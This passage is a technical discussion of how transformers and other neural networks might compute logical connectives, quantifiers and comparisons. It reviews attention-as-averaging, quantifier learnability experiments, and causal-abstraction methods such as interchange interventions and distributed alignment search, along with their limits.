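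Suppose the earlier network, with two slots and one shared unit for "and", must detect red squares half the time and blue circles the other half, and that all nine kinds of object are equally common. The shared unit is on for red squares in the first task and for blue circles in the second. Red squares also appear in the second task, but the unit stays off for them. So there are three equally common cases where the unit is on or the formula "red and square" is true, and both hold in only one of them, which gives an IoU of 1/3.

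No formula built by adding one colour or shape at a time does better. The formula for the exact set of objects, "(red and square) or (blue and circle)", has the same structure as xor, so the search can't build it. Even that formula would score only 1/2, because the unit's activity depends on the task as well as the object, and the concept list describes only objects. The search would thus rate the shared operator as poorly explained and the nine special-purpose units as ideal examples of conjunction.

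## Quantifiers and relations between objects

The rule "same shape as a blue object" can't be expressed with connectives alone, because applying it means comparing an object with the rest of its set. A network needs a set of objects to range over, a property to check for each one (being blue) and a comparison between each one and the object it is judging (having the same shape). It then has to combine the results into one answer, however many objects there are.

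Languages with quantifiers fit human learning curves better than languages without them, but the curves did not determine which quantifiers people have. In transformers, the networks behind most current language models, the search for quantifiers can start from the architecture, because it includes a step that combines information from any number of objects.

### Attention as an average

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of positions, each with its own list of activations. Attention moves information between positions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, write the output of one attention head at position *i* as

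*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) / Σₖ *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ₖ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the list of activations at position *j*, *v*ⱼ is what the head takes from that position, and *s* scores how much position *j* matters to position *i*. The weights add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average.

Suppose that each of five objects has its own position, and that a head takes the value 1 from every blue object and 0 from every other. If all the scores are equal, each weight is 1/5 and the output is *k*/5, where *k* is the number of blue objects. In general it is *k*/*n*. "Exists" then tests whether the average is above 0, "for all" whether it equals 1, and "most" whether it is above 1/2. For five objects, thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 do the work of 0 and 1 and leave some room for error:

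| Blue objects | Average | Exists (above 0.1) | Most (above 0.5) | For all (above 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | 0.2 | true | false | false |
| 2 | 0.4 | true | false | false |
| 3 | 0.6 | true | true | false |
| 4 | 0.8 | true | true | false |
| 5 | 1 | true | true | true |

With only two values to average, "exists" is the same as "or" and "for all" is the same as "and". This is the threshold unit described earlier, except that it takes a mean instead of a sum.

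One average and one threshold are enough to compute any of the three quantifiers. In logic, "most" takes a much longer formula when written with only "and" and "or". For five objects, one can write "most are blue" as an "or" of ten "and"s, one for each group of three objects. For 20 objects, the same format takes 167,960 "and"s, whereas "there exists a blue object" takes a chain of 20 terms. First-order logic adds "exists" and "for all" to the connectives, but no single first-order formula expresses "most" for sets of every size, because each formula has a fixed number of quantifiers and can refer to only a fixed number of objects at once. A formula can still express "at least three" by referring to three different objects.

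With an average, the number of thresholds needed depends instead on how often the answer changes as the number of blue objects rises. For five objects, "exactly two" needs two thresholds, at 0.3 and 0.5, because the answer changes twice. "An even number" needs five because the answer changes with each additional blue object.

### Comparing objects and restricting the set

The score *s* depends on two positions, so it can compare two objects. Suppose a set contains a red circle, a blue circle, a green circle, a blue square and a green triangle. To apply the rule "same shape as a blue object" to the red circle, a head at that position can give equal weight to the other two circles and none to anything else, with a value of 1 for blue objects and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/2, which is above 0, so the rule is true of the red circle. The head has to exclude its own object, because otherwise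 every blue object would satisfy the rule by matching itself.

The same mechanism can restrict a quantifier to part of the set. For "most blue objects are circles", a head can give equal weight to the blue objects and take a value of 1 from each circle. "Every blue object is a circle" can be rephrased as a claim about the whole set, "every object is a circle or not blue", but "most blue objects are circles" can't be rephrased that way just by joining the two properties with a connective. If 100 of 101 objects are red squares, those 100 determine the result of any majority vote over the whole set, even though they are irrelevant to whether most blue objects are circles.

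A restricted average is undefined when nothing is blue, because all the weights are zero. Real attention weights are positive, so the head would return an average over irrelevant objects. By the usual convention in logic, "every blue object is a circle" is true when there are no blue objects, so the network would need another way to get this case right.

### Longer lists and sharper attention

Neighbouring values of *k*/*n* differ by 1/*n*, so the best threshold leaves a margin of 1/(2*n*), which is 0.1 for five objects and 0.005 for 100. A fixed threshold can also fail on longer lists. One blue object among ten gives an average of 0.1, which does not exceed the threshold of 0.1 that worked for five.

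Rounding adds a further limit. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a head whose numbers have *p* bits can give nonzero weight to at most 2^(2^*p*) positions, and that equal weights round to zero on long enough inputs. This hardly matters in practice, since they estimate that the common 16-bit formats allow equal attention over about 10⁸ or 10⁴² positions, depending on the format. Rounding erases differences between averages close to 1 on much shorter inputs. The format bfloat16 has no values between 1 − 1/256 and 1, so a network that stores its average in bfloat16 gets 1 whether 999 or all 1,000 of 1,000 objects are blue. The network can avoid the problem by averaging "not blue" and testing whether the result is above 0, because bfloat16 represents 1/1000 quite accurately.

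A head can also focus on the objects that matter. Transformers usually compute *s* as *e* raised to some score. If blue objects score *β* higher than the rest, the average becomes

*k* e^*β* / (*k* e^*β* + *n* − *k*)

With *β* = 5, each blue object has about 148 times the weight of any other. For 100 objects this gives:

| Blue objects | Equal attention | Focused attention (*β* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
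| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.990 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

Focusing makes "exists" easy, since a single blue object raises the average from 0 to 0.6. It also helps with "for all" if the head focuses on objects that aren't blue, since any such object is a counterexample. But it makes "most" harder, because the gap between the averages for 40 and 60 blue objects shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.006. The average also still depends on the number of objects, *n*. With 1,000 objects, one blue object gives only 0.13, and *β* has to grow with the logarithm of *n* to keep the average at 0.6.

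### Which logic describes a transformer?

Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers whose numerical precision, measured in bits, grows at most logarithmically with input length. They prove that for every such transformer that answers yes or no, some sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers is true of exactly the inputs to which the transformer answers yes. The quantifiers range over positions in the input. Besides "exists" and "for all", the logic has a quantifier M, which means "for at least half of the positions". To express "more than half are blue", one can negate "at least half are not blue".

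One example is a sentence that describes strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It requires that at least half of the letters be a, at least half be b, and no b come before an a. First-order logic without the majority quantifier M cannot express even the simpler condition that a string has more b's than a's.

According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), plain first-order logic covers transformers with hard attention (where a head reads only from the highest-scoring positions) but not those with ordinary soft attention. This fits the example with 100 objects, where focusing helped "exists" and hurt "most". The paper also defines a majority quantifier over pairs of positions. For example, among three circles and two squares, 13 of the 25 ordered pairs (including each object paired with itself) have the same shape, so "most pairs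 have the same shape" is true.

These theorems don't show that trained transformers contain majority quantifiers. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result goes in one direction. Every transformer of this kind has a matching sentence, but they believe many sentences have no matching transformer. They hope people will one day translate trained networks into such sentences to understand them, but the theorem guarantees only that the sentence and the transformer give the same output for each input, not that their parts correspond.

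The problem of equivalent bases also applies to quantifiers. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the majority quantifier M can define "exactly *k*" and "at least *k*". "Exists" means "at least one", so two sentences can define the same function, one using "exists" and the other building it from majorities.

A function can also be hard to learn even if a short sentence expresses it. "An even number of objects are blue" is easy to write in this logic as "either no object is blue, or exactly *k* objects are blue for some *k* whose last binary digit is 0". Yet this is parity over all the objects, and gradient descent struggles with the parity of even a few features. Conversely, GPT-4's failure to state quantified rules in the wudsy experiment doesn't show that the architecture can't compute them, since one suitable attention head and a threshold are enough for "exists".

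### Training curves for quantifiers

To find out which quantifiers networks learn easily, one has to train them. In 2019 Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik did so to explain why languages have simple words for some quantifiers and not for others. Linguists have proposed that the quantifiers behind such words share three properties. For sentences of the form "Q of the As are Bs", such as "most of the dots are red", these are:

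- Monotonicity: as more things become B, the sentence can only change from false to true (as with "most"), or only from true to false (as with "few").
- Quantity: only the numbers of objects matter, not their order. "The first three" lacks this property.
- Conservativity: Bs that aren't As make no difference. "Not only" lacks this property, because "not only dots are red" is about red things that aren't dots.

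They used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of what came before. Each object carried one of four labels (both A and B, only A, only B, or neither) and a set had up to 20 objects. A network learned two quantifiers at once, and Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recorded when its accuracy on new examples passed 95% for good. They repeated this 30 times for each pair:

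| Has the property | Lacks it | Learned sooner |
|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at least 4 |
| at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at most 3 |
| at least 3 | the first 3 | at least 3 |
| at least 3 | the last 3 | at least 3 |
| not all | not only | no significant difference |
| most of the As are Bs | there are more As than Bs | no significant difference |

They included "the last 3" because LSTMs can lose track of the beginning of a long sequence, which would by itself make "the first 3" hard. The difference was larger for "the last 3", so poor memory doesn't explain it.

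The result for monotonicity fits the idea that difficulty depends on how often the answer changes as the count rises. The answer changes once for "at least 4" and twice for "at least 6 or at most 2". But a network that reads one object at a time also has to count further for the second quantifier, up to six instead of four. The training data also matter. Under the study's sampling procedure, sets with six or more relevant objects should make up only about an eighth of the balanced examples for the non-monotone quantifier. A network that had learned just "at most 2" would then score about 88%, and would reach 95% only after learning the rarer case.

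The two null results for conservativity follow from the design. Swapping the labels "only A" and "only B" turns "not all" into "not only". Both labels are equally common and the starting weights are random, so neither quantifier can be harder on average. The other pair is equivalent in the same way, because each quantifier is true when one label occurs more often than another. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expected this, and suggest that conservativity comes from how meanings combine in sentences rather than from how easily individual words are learned.

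### From hand-picked pairs to whole families

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) acknowledge in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that a few hand-picked pairs may not represent quantifiers in general. They describe a larger experiment in which Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) generated a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar and scored each one's monotonicity by how much knowing the closest monotone quantifier reduces uncertainty about it. More monotone quantifiers were easier to learn. In *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik found that adults show similar preferences.

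Small preferences can also accumulate when networks learn from one another. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, simulated 300 generations of ten networks, each of which learned from examples labelled by a network of the previous generation. The simulations began with random quantifiers, which are rarely close to monotone, and in many settings ended with almost fully monotone ones.

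Formula length might instead explain monotonicity. Van de Pol and colleagues (2023) found that monotone quantifiers tend to have shorter formulas in a language built from set operations and connectives. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, compared the two explanations on Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld's data. Ease of learning predicted monotonicity much better than formula length did, and adding length to ease of learning improved the prediction very little. The comparison measured length in only one formal language, though, so the result may not hold for others.

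*Cognitive Thermometers* argues that ease of learning is a property of the meanings themselves. The main evidence is that roughly the same quantifiers are easy for both LSTMs and transformers to learn. The paper proposes the claim as a general thesis but acknowledges that it cannot hold for every possible learner and every possible set of meanings.

If the thesis is right, it weakens the case for inferring primitives from training curves. A transformer can average over all the objects in one step, while an LSTM has to update a running memory. If these different mechanisms produce the same order of difficulty, we can't use that order to determine which of them a network has. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had already suggested in 2019 that researchers look inside the trained networks to see how they verify quantifiers.

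### "Same" and "different" inside vision transformers

Some of the best internal evidence concerns how networks compare objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a position. They trained the models to judge whether two objects matched in both colour and shape, using 16 colours and 16 shapes. In a harder task, the image contained two pairs of objects, and the answer was "same" if both pairs matched or neither did. This amounts to judging each pair as same or different, then applying "iff" to the two results. Models pretrained on large image collections with the CLIP or DINOv2 methods got at least 97% right on both tasks.

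The CLIP model's processing had two stages. In the early layers, attention stayed mostly within each object, and attention from each object to its partner peaked at layer 5 or 6. On the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked later, as one would expect if the model compares objects first and relations afterwards. Lepori and colleagues could transfer one object's colour to another in the early layers without affecting the shape.

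They then tested whether the comparison works for any colour or only for familiar ones. They replaced the colour information of both objects with artificial activations, either identical or different, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. This worked best when they added the activations of two real colours and less well when they blended them. It had little success with values sampled from the typical range of each dimension and none with random vectors. They found a similar pattern for shape. The model therefore seems to reuse one comparison on new arguments, as a primitive must, but only when those arguments resemble ones it has learned.

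The harder task also shows that a probe can decode a relation at a layer where the model doesn't use it. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could decode whether a pair was "same" or "different". When Lepori and colleagues added the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5, the model reliably behaved as if the pair didn't match. In later layers the probe still worked, but the intervention mostly failed, perhaps because the model had already passed the result on. Adding the direction for a pair's existing relation made little difference at any layer.

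Models with the same architecture but no earlier training did much worse, reaching 76.5% on the simple task and 50.1%, about chance, on the harder one. Lepori and colleagues then added a training objective for keeping colour and shape separate, and another that pushed attention to follow the two stages. Either objective alone raised accuracy on the simple task to about 94%. The harder task required both. With them, the model scored 94.1% on familiar combinations of shape and colour and 77.4% on new ones. The architecture could evidently support a good solution that ordinary training on these images didn't produce.

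A comparison is only one part of evaluating "same shape as a blue object". The images always contained two or four objects in fixed pairs, so the models never had to search a set of varying size or combine the results of many comparisons.

### Counting inside networks

Counting comes closer to quantifiers, because a network that has the number of blue objects needs only a threshold to answer "exists" or "most". Several recent studies report that networks contain a count but don't put it to proper use. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), linear probes could decode counts from language models, but the count directions were perpendicular to the ones that produce digits. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations *h* by a fixed list of numbers *w* for that token. If the count *c* lies along a direction *d*, the score is

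(*h* + *cd*) · *w* = *h* · *w* + *c*(*d* · *w*)

When *d* and *w* are perpendicular, *d* · *w* is zero, so the count has no effect on the score. The count could still affect whether the model outputs "True" or "False", so a model that fails to write down a number may still handle a quantifier correctly.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) similarly attributes counting errors to a failure to route information to the output. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites research on character counting in which the early and middle layers encoded the correct count and the late layers suppressed it. If networks often encode the correct count but fail to output it, their errors on quantified rules don't necessarily come from a missing quantifier.

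The evidence for vision models is more mixed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers that count objects, the activations that affect the answer are not always the ones from which the count can be decoded. *Counting Circuits* (2026) finds that vision-language models struggle to count even fewer than ten black dots. It also criticises earlier studies for relying on probes, because their artificial images were so simple that a probe's success meant little.

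None of these studies distinguishes a model that computes a quantifier directly from one that counts objects and then applies a threshold. They test models on how many objects there are or whether two objects match, not on whether some, most or all of a set have a property. The two methods are hard to tell apart from a model's outputs, because "there exists a blue object" and "the number of blue objects is above zero" are true of the same sets.

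Activations could help tell them apart. With equal attention over five objects, the signal behind "exists" rises in equal steps from 0.2 for one blue object to 1 for five, so a probe could recover the number. With focused attention at *β* = 5, the signal jumps to 0.97 for the first blue object and barely changes after that, so it would be odd to call it a count. Researchers could look for this difference by varying the number of blue objects while the correct answer stays "true". However, a network might also hold a count elsewhere that it doesn't use for the rule.

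A network might also use the same average for "exists", "most" and "for all", and change only the threshold. The average would then be the reusable operation, and the quantifiers would be built from it, much as "and" can be built from nand gates.

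## Testing by intervention which operations a network uses

Researchers can test whether a network computes its quantifiers from one shared average by changing the activations and comparing the new output with the one a shared average would produce. This intervention is needed because outputs and probes alone cannot show whether the network uses that average.

### Checking a formula step by step

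Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network implements a formula. The researcher writes the formula as a graph with a node for each intermediate result. The graph for "(red and square) or blue", for example, has a node for "red and square" that feeds into the "or". An alignment matches each node to part of the network's activations. The network implements the formula if changing any matched part affects the network's output in the same way that changing its node affects the graph's output.

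Researchers usually make such a change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input, copy the activations matched to a node, and paste them into a run on a base input. If the base is a red circle and the source is a red square, pasting in the activations for "red and square" should change the answer from no to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the graph's output under the same swap.

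A swap can fail because the alignment is wrong, even if the formula is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

*h*₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. Suppose a researcher matches *h*₁ to the first input and *h*₂ to the second. If that match were right, copying *h*₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would change the output to "true". But *h*₁ is 0.60 in the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 in the base, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". The swap fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees separates the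 inputs again, and swapping the first rotated coordinate then changes the output to "true".

### Learning which directions to swap

Larger networks have too many possible rotations to try by hand, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one:

1. Choose a graph, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each node.
2. Pick pairs of base and source inputs and work out from the graph what the output should be after each swap.
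3. Rotate the activations *h* of both runs to get *z* = *Rh*. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base's *z* with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Adjust *R* by gradient descent until the outputs agree with the graph as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

They tried DAS on small networks that receive four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and decide whether (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*). The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The networks solved the task perfectly, including for objects they had not seen in training. Three graphs with different intermediate nodes could explain this success, and DAS achieved the following best IIA for each:

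| Intermediate nodes | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = *x* and *y* = *z* | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *w* = *x* only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The identity of *w* | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Chance is about 0.5, so the first layer seems to compute whether each pair matches. Searching over groups of single units, without a rotation, reached only 0.60 for the graph with both equalities. The scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs.

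The graph treats the final comparison of the two results as a single step. A network that builds this "iff" from "and", "or" and "not" would match the graph as well as one that computes it in a single step. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the steps in a graph are primitive. Finding out how the network computes "iff" requires adding and testing more nodes.

### A result, or just its ingredients?

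Swapping the right directions can also transfer a relation that the network hasn't computed yet. Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The first sentence entails the second if its word entails the other word, and a "not" in both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. Using DAS, they found a perfect alignment between layer 9 and a graph with one node for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second.

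They then learned a second rotation to test whether the directions for word entailment could be split further. The directions split into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT apparently stored the two words there, and moving both at once also moved the relation between them. In the equality networks, the same test on *w* = *x* did not find the identity of *w* (IIA of about 0.5), so those networks seem to have computed the relation itself.

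This check is essential for connectives. Suppose a researcher finds directions for "red and square" and sets some of them to their values for a red circle and the rest to their values for a blue square. The conjunction is false for both objects, so if the directions encode only its result, it should also be false for the mixture. If they encode colour and shape separately, one possible mixture combines "red" with "square" and makes the conjunction true.

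### Two ways to compute xor

Interventions can distinguish networks that no ordinary input can tell apart. Consider two formulas for xor:

- One alone: (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)
- Not both: (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

When the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), "*a* and not *b*" and "*b* and not *a*" in the one-alone version are false for both inputs, so swapping either or both leaves the output at 0. In the not-both version, swapping only "*a* or *b*" changes it from 0 to 1 while "*a* and *b*" keeps its base value of 0, so the output becomes 1.

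An output of 0 is only weak evidence for the one-alone version, because a bad alignment might also have no effect, so it helps to add a pair for which this version predicts a change. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 1), swapping "*a* and not *b*" changes the one-alone version's output from 1 to 0. Swapping "*a* or *b*" in the not-both version does nothing, because it is true for both inputs.

An output of 1 from the original swap isn't conclusive either. If the researcher accidentally swaps the input *a* itself, the base (0, 0) becomes (1, 0), whose xor is also 1. Four swaps are enough to separate all the possibilities:

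| Base | Source | One alone: swap "*a* and not *b*" | Not both: swap "*a* or *b*" | Swap *a* itself | Swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An average over all swaps can hide these differences. A swap with no effect would still agree with the prediction for "*a* or *b*" in 11 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an IIA of 69%, and it would score the same for "*a* and not *b*". Researchers should therefore report results for the informative pairs separately.

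Swaps can also create combinations that never occur naturally. Copying the value of "*a* and *b*" from the run on input (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) makes "*a* and *b*" true while "*a* or *b*" is false. This combination distinguishes two possible last steps that agree on all ordinary inputs. The output is 0 if the last step is "and not", and 1 if it is the xor of the two intermediate results.

But swaps cannot choose between {and, or, not} and {nand}. A network can compute xor in four nand steps:

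*m* = *a* nand *b*

*p* = *a* nand *m*

*q* = *b* nand *m*

output = *p* nand *q*

*p* is false exactly when "*a* and not *b*" is true, and *q* is false exactly when "*b* and not *a*" is true. Swapping *p* therefore has the same effect as swapping "*a* and not *b*" in the one-alone version. The presence of *m* doesn't show which version the network uses, because a network could also compute "*a* and *b*" first and use it in "*a* and not (*a* and *b*)". Swaps can identify the intermediate results that a network uses only up to negation, because they don't show whether a high activation means true or false.

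### Testing for reuse

If a network reuses an operation, it should compute it in the same place for different arguments. To test this, one could learn the directions for "red and square" and use them unchanged on a task that asks whether an object is a blue circle. Copying the values along these directions from the run on a blue circle into the run on a blue square should change the answer from no to yes. If the network instead has a dedicated unit for each pair, the unit for "red and square" is off for both objects, so copying its value should not change the answer.

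This test can wrongly indicate a shared operation if nine dedicated units all feed a single direction for "the answer is yes". Swapping that direction would work for every pair, although the network shares only the answer. Disabling the component that combines the arguments is a better test, because only the loss of a shared "and" would remove both conjunctions but leave the single features intact.

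Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, disabled parts of networks that had learned conjunctions. In one task, the network saw four images, each showing two shapes, and had to find the odd one out. In the other three images, one shape was inside the other *and* touching it. They searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" while ignoring "touching", and then removed those weights from the full network. The removal should impair detection of "inside" much more than detection of "touching" if separate parts of the network detect the two conditions, but should impair both equally if the network has learned only a template for the whole combination.

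Lepori and colleagues ran this test on image networks, with rules about position, contact and number, and on a small version of BERT, with rules about grammatical agreement. The results generally suggested that the networks used separate weights for separate rules, but the evidence was not always strong. In the task that combined number and contact, the network seemed to detect contact with a small set of weights but to handle number with weights spread more widely. Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so they repeated the search on networks with random weights. Three of their results did not differ significantly from this control. Training on other text beforehand made the separation in BERT more reliable, but they found no such benefit for images.

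These results show that a network can keep the two parts of a conjunction separate, but not that it has a reusable "and", because each network learned only one conjunction. To test for a reusable "and", one could train a network on several conjunctions and search for weights whose removal stops it from detecting "red and square" but leaves it able to detect "red" and "square" individually. If the network uses one operation for all its conjunctions, removing those weights should also stop it from detecting "blue and circle".

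The evidence on reuse is mixed. According to Lepori and colleagues, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber found in 2021 that the weights which solved one part of a compositional dataset often failed on other parts. But they didn't search for a specific operation, such as a general "repeat" that turns "jump twice" into two jumps. The later experiments on vision transformers are more encouraging, because a model's same-or-different judgement followed artificial colours and shapes if these resembled real ones. However, those experiments tested a comparison between two objects, not a logical connective.

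### Several formulas can fit one network

More than one formula can align perfectly with the same network. In the small xor network where two candidate algorithms passed every swap, Méloux and colleagues found 159 alignments for these two alone. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of their networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

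This objection is serious because it doesn't depend on a flawed search. The networks were small enough to check every possibility, and the formulas that passed did meet the criterion. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 subnetworks in its last few layers that could each do those layers' work, so the problem may not be limited to networks with two inputs.

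The numbers may overstate how much the explanations disagree, however. In another xor network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas and found that four passed. One was the not-both version, and another was

not ((*a* and *b*) or not (*a* or *b*))

which uses the same intermediate results, with "*a* or *b*" negated. The remaining two were longer formulas that repeated "*a* or *b*". None used "*a* and not *b*". The interventions therefore did choose between the two ways of computing xor in this network, and left open only how to write the surviving one.

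Interventions also ruled out much more than ordinary inputs did. When Méloux and colleagues searched for logic gates consistent with the activations of this same network, they found 114,230 readings, whereas the four formulas had only 12 alignments in total. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the search for gate readings allowed more connectives and covered many subnetworks. But part of the difference arises because interventions can separate readings that ordinary inputs can't. In some readings, for example, a unit receives "*a* nand *b*" and "*a* nor *b*". On ordinary inputs, the nand is true whenever the nor is, so "or" gives the same result as copying the nand. A swap from (1, 1) into (0, 0) can make the nand false while the nor stays true, and then the two readings predict different values.

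Méloux and colleagues suggest that it may not matter if several formulas remain when the goal is only to predict or control the network. A researcher who wants to identify the network's primitives can accept several formulas only if they agree about the operation in question.

### Alignments that do the computing

A rotation is a fairly limited transformation, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form of DAS that allows any invertible function from the activations to a new set of coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any such function is allowed, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it.

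A small version of the argument uses the four inputs of xor, numbered from 0 to 3. A function turns a layer's activations into two coordinates, each of which contains the number of the whole input. An ordinary input therefore gives two equal coordinates. Swapping in one coordinate from a different input gives a mixed pair, such as (3, 0), which no ordinary input produces. The function can turn each of the 12 mixed pairs back into activations that make the network give the desired answer. Because it acts as a lookup table for the results of the swaps, it works equally well for the one-alone version, the not-both version, or any other graph that computes xor.

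The full proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that every layer preserves the differences between them, that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, that the network is large enough to fit the graph, and that the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that most of these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge exceptions, such as models that cannot produce every word in their vocabulary.

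The problem also appears with functions that researchers can learn in practice. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with a flexible, nonlinear alignment, IIA no longer declined from layer 1 to layer 3. The layer in which a network seems to compute equality therefore depends on the alignment's flexibility. The nonlinear alignment also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights.

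The paper also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The graph had one node for the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A powerful probe raises the same difficulty, but here the alignment can also supply the computation that seems to explain the network's behaviour.

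Flexible alignments didn't always succeed. In the equality task, the graph with only the identity of *w* stayed near 50% for every type of alignment. Sutter and colleagues think this happened because their function was too small, since the activations seemed to contain the identity of *w*. Their theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

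### Restricting the alignment

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations as alignments. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with the largest Pythia model, linear alignments improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while a sufficiently flexible nonlinear alignment was nearly perfect from the start. This is good evidence that a rotation's success depends more on what the model has learned than a flexible nonlinear alignment's does. But the linear alignments sometimes had a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

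Sutter and colleagues consider a linear restriction sensible if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly, but they see no principled way to choose it in general. For connectives, there is at least a partial reason to expect linear storage, because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations and can therefore directly read a truth value that lies along one direction. It probably can't as easily use a value that only a deep nonlinear function can extract. Some features lie around circles instead, so this argument supports starting with a linear alignment but not ruling out the alternatives.

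The number of dimensions also matters. Choosing one direction in BERT's 768-dimensional layer involves 767 free parameters, while choosing a 256-dimensional subspace involves 131,072. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random equality networks, it couldn't raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Ideally, a single truth value would need only one direction. In their trained equality network with 16 units per layer, one dimension per relation gave an IIA of 0.88, two gave 0.97 and eight gave 1.00. Reaching 0.88 with one dimension is more impressive than the later gains, since the extra dimensions could carry other information.

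*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version of DAS that learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. Researchers no longer have to search for that number by hand, but they still have to check whether the learned space has more dimensions than should be necessary to represent a truth value.

### Testing swaps on new cases

Another reply is to test an alignment on swaps it wasn't trained on, as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does. This prevents the alignment from memorising individual pairs of inputs, but it isn't enough, because Sutter and colleagues also measured IIA on separate test data and still got perfect scores on random language models.

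Their learned alignment no longer worked when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. The test data therefore have to include new values, not just new combinations of familiar ones. As with probes, one could learn the alignment for "and" from red squares and blue circles, then test it on green triangles, for which a lookup table would have no entry.

A failure on new values would be harder to interpret, because the network itself might handle only a limited range of arguments, as the vision transformers did when they ignored random vectors. A fair test should therefore use values on which the unaltered network answers correctly.

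### Networks with known programs

None of this shows how often the method finds the right formula, because nobody knows the right formula for an ordinary trained network. It can help to test whether the method recovers the program of a network whose program is already known. Geiger and colleagues' "and" network is a tiny example. They chose its weights, so they knew that swapping single units had failed because of the alignment.

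*Tracr* (2023) makes larger tests possible by compiling human-readable code into transformer weights. The paper proposes using the compiled transformers to evaluate interpretability tools. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering the program from the weights.

To test a method for identifying connectives, one could compile both versions of xor and a version made of nand steps into networks, then ask researchers who don't know which is which to identify them. A good method should let them distinguish the one-alone version from the not-both version. If they also claimed to distinguish nand steps from equivalent steps in {and, or, not} by swaps alone, that would indicate an error. The test should also include a lookup table, to check whether the method finds connectives where there are none. Randomly rotating the compiled activations would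 make the test fairer, since a compiler may put each variable somewhere easier to find than training would.

Passing such a test would be only a minimum requirement. *Tracr* describes important limits in how expressive, efficient and realistic compiled transformers are, and says people are unlikely to compile a full language model. A method that works on compiled programs may fail on a trained network, which may contain redundant copies of an operation or mix many features in the same units.

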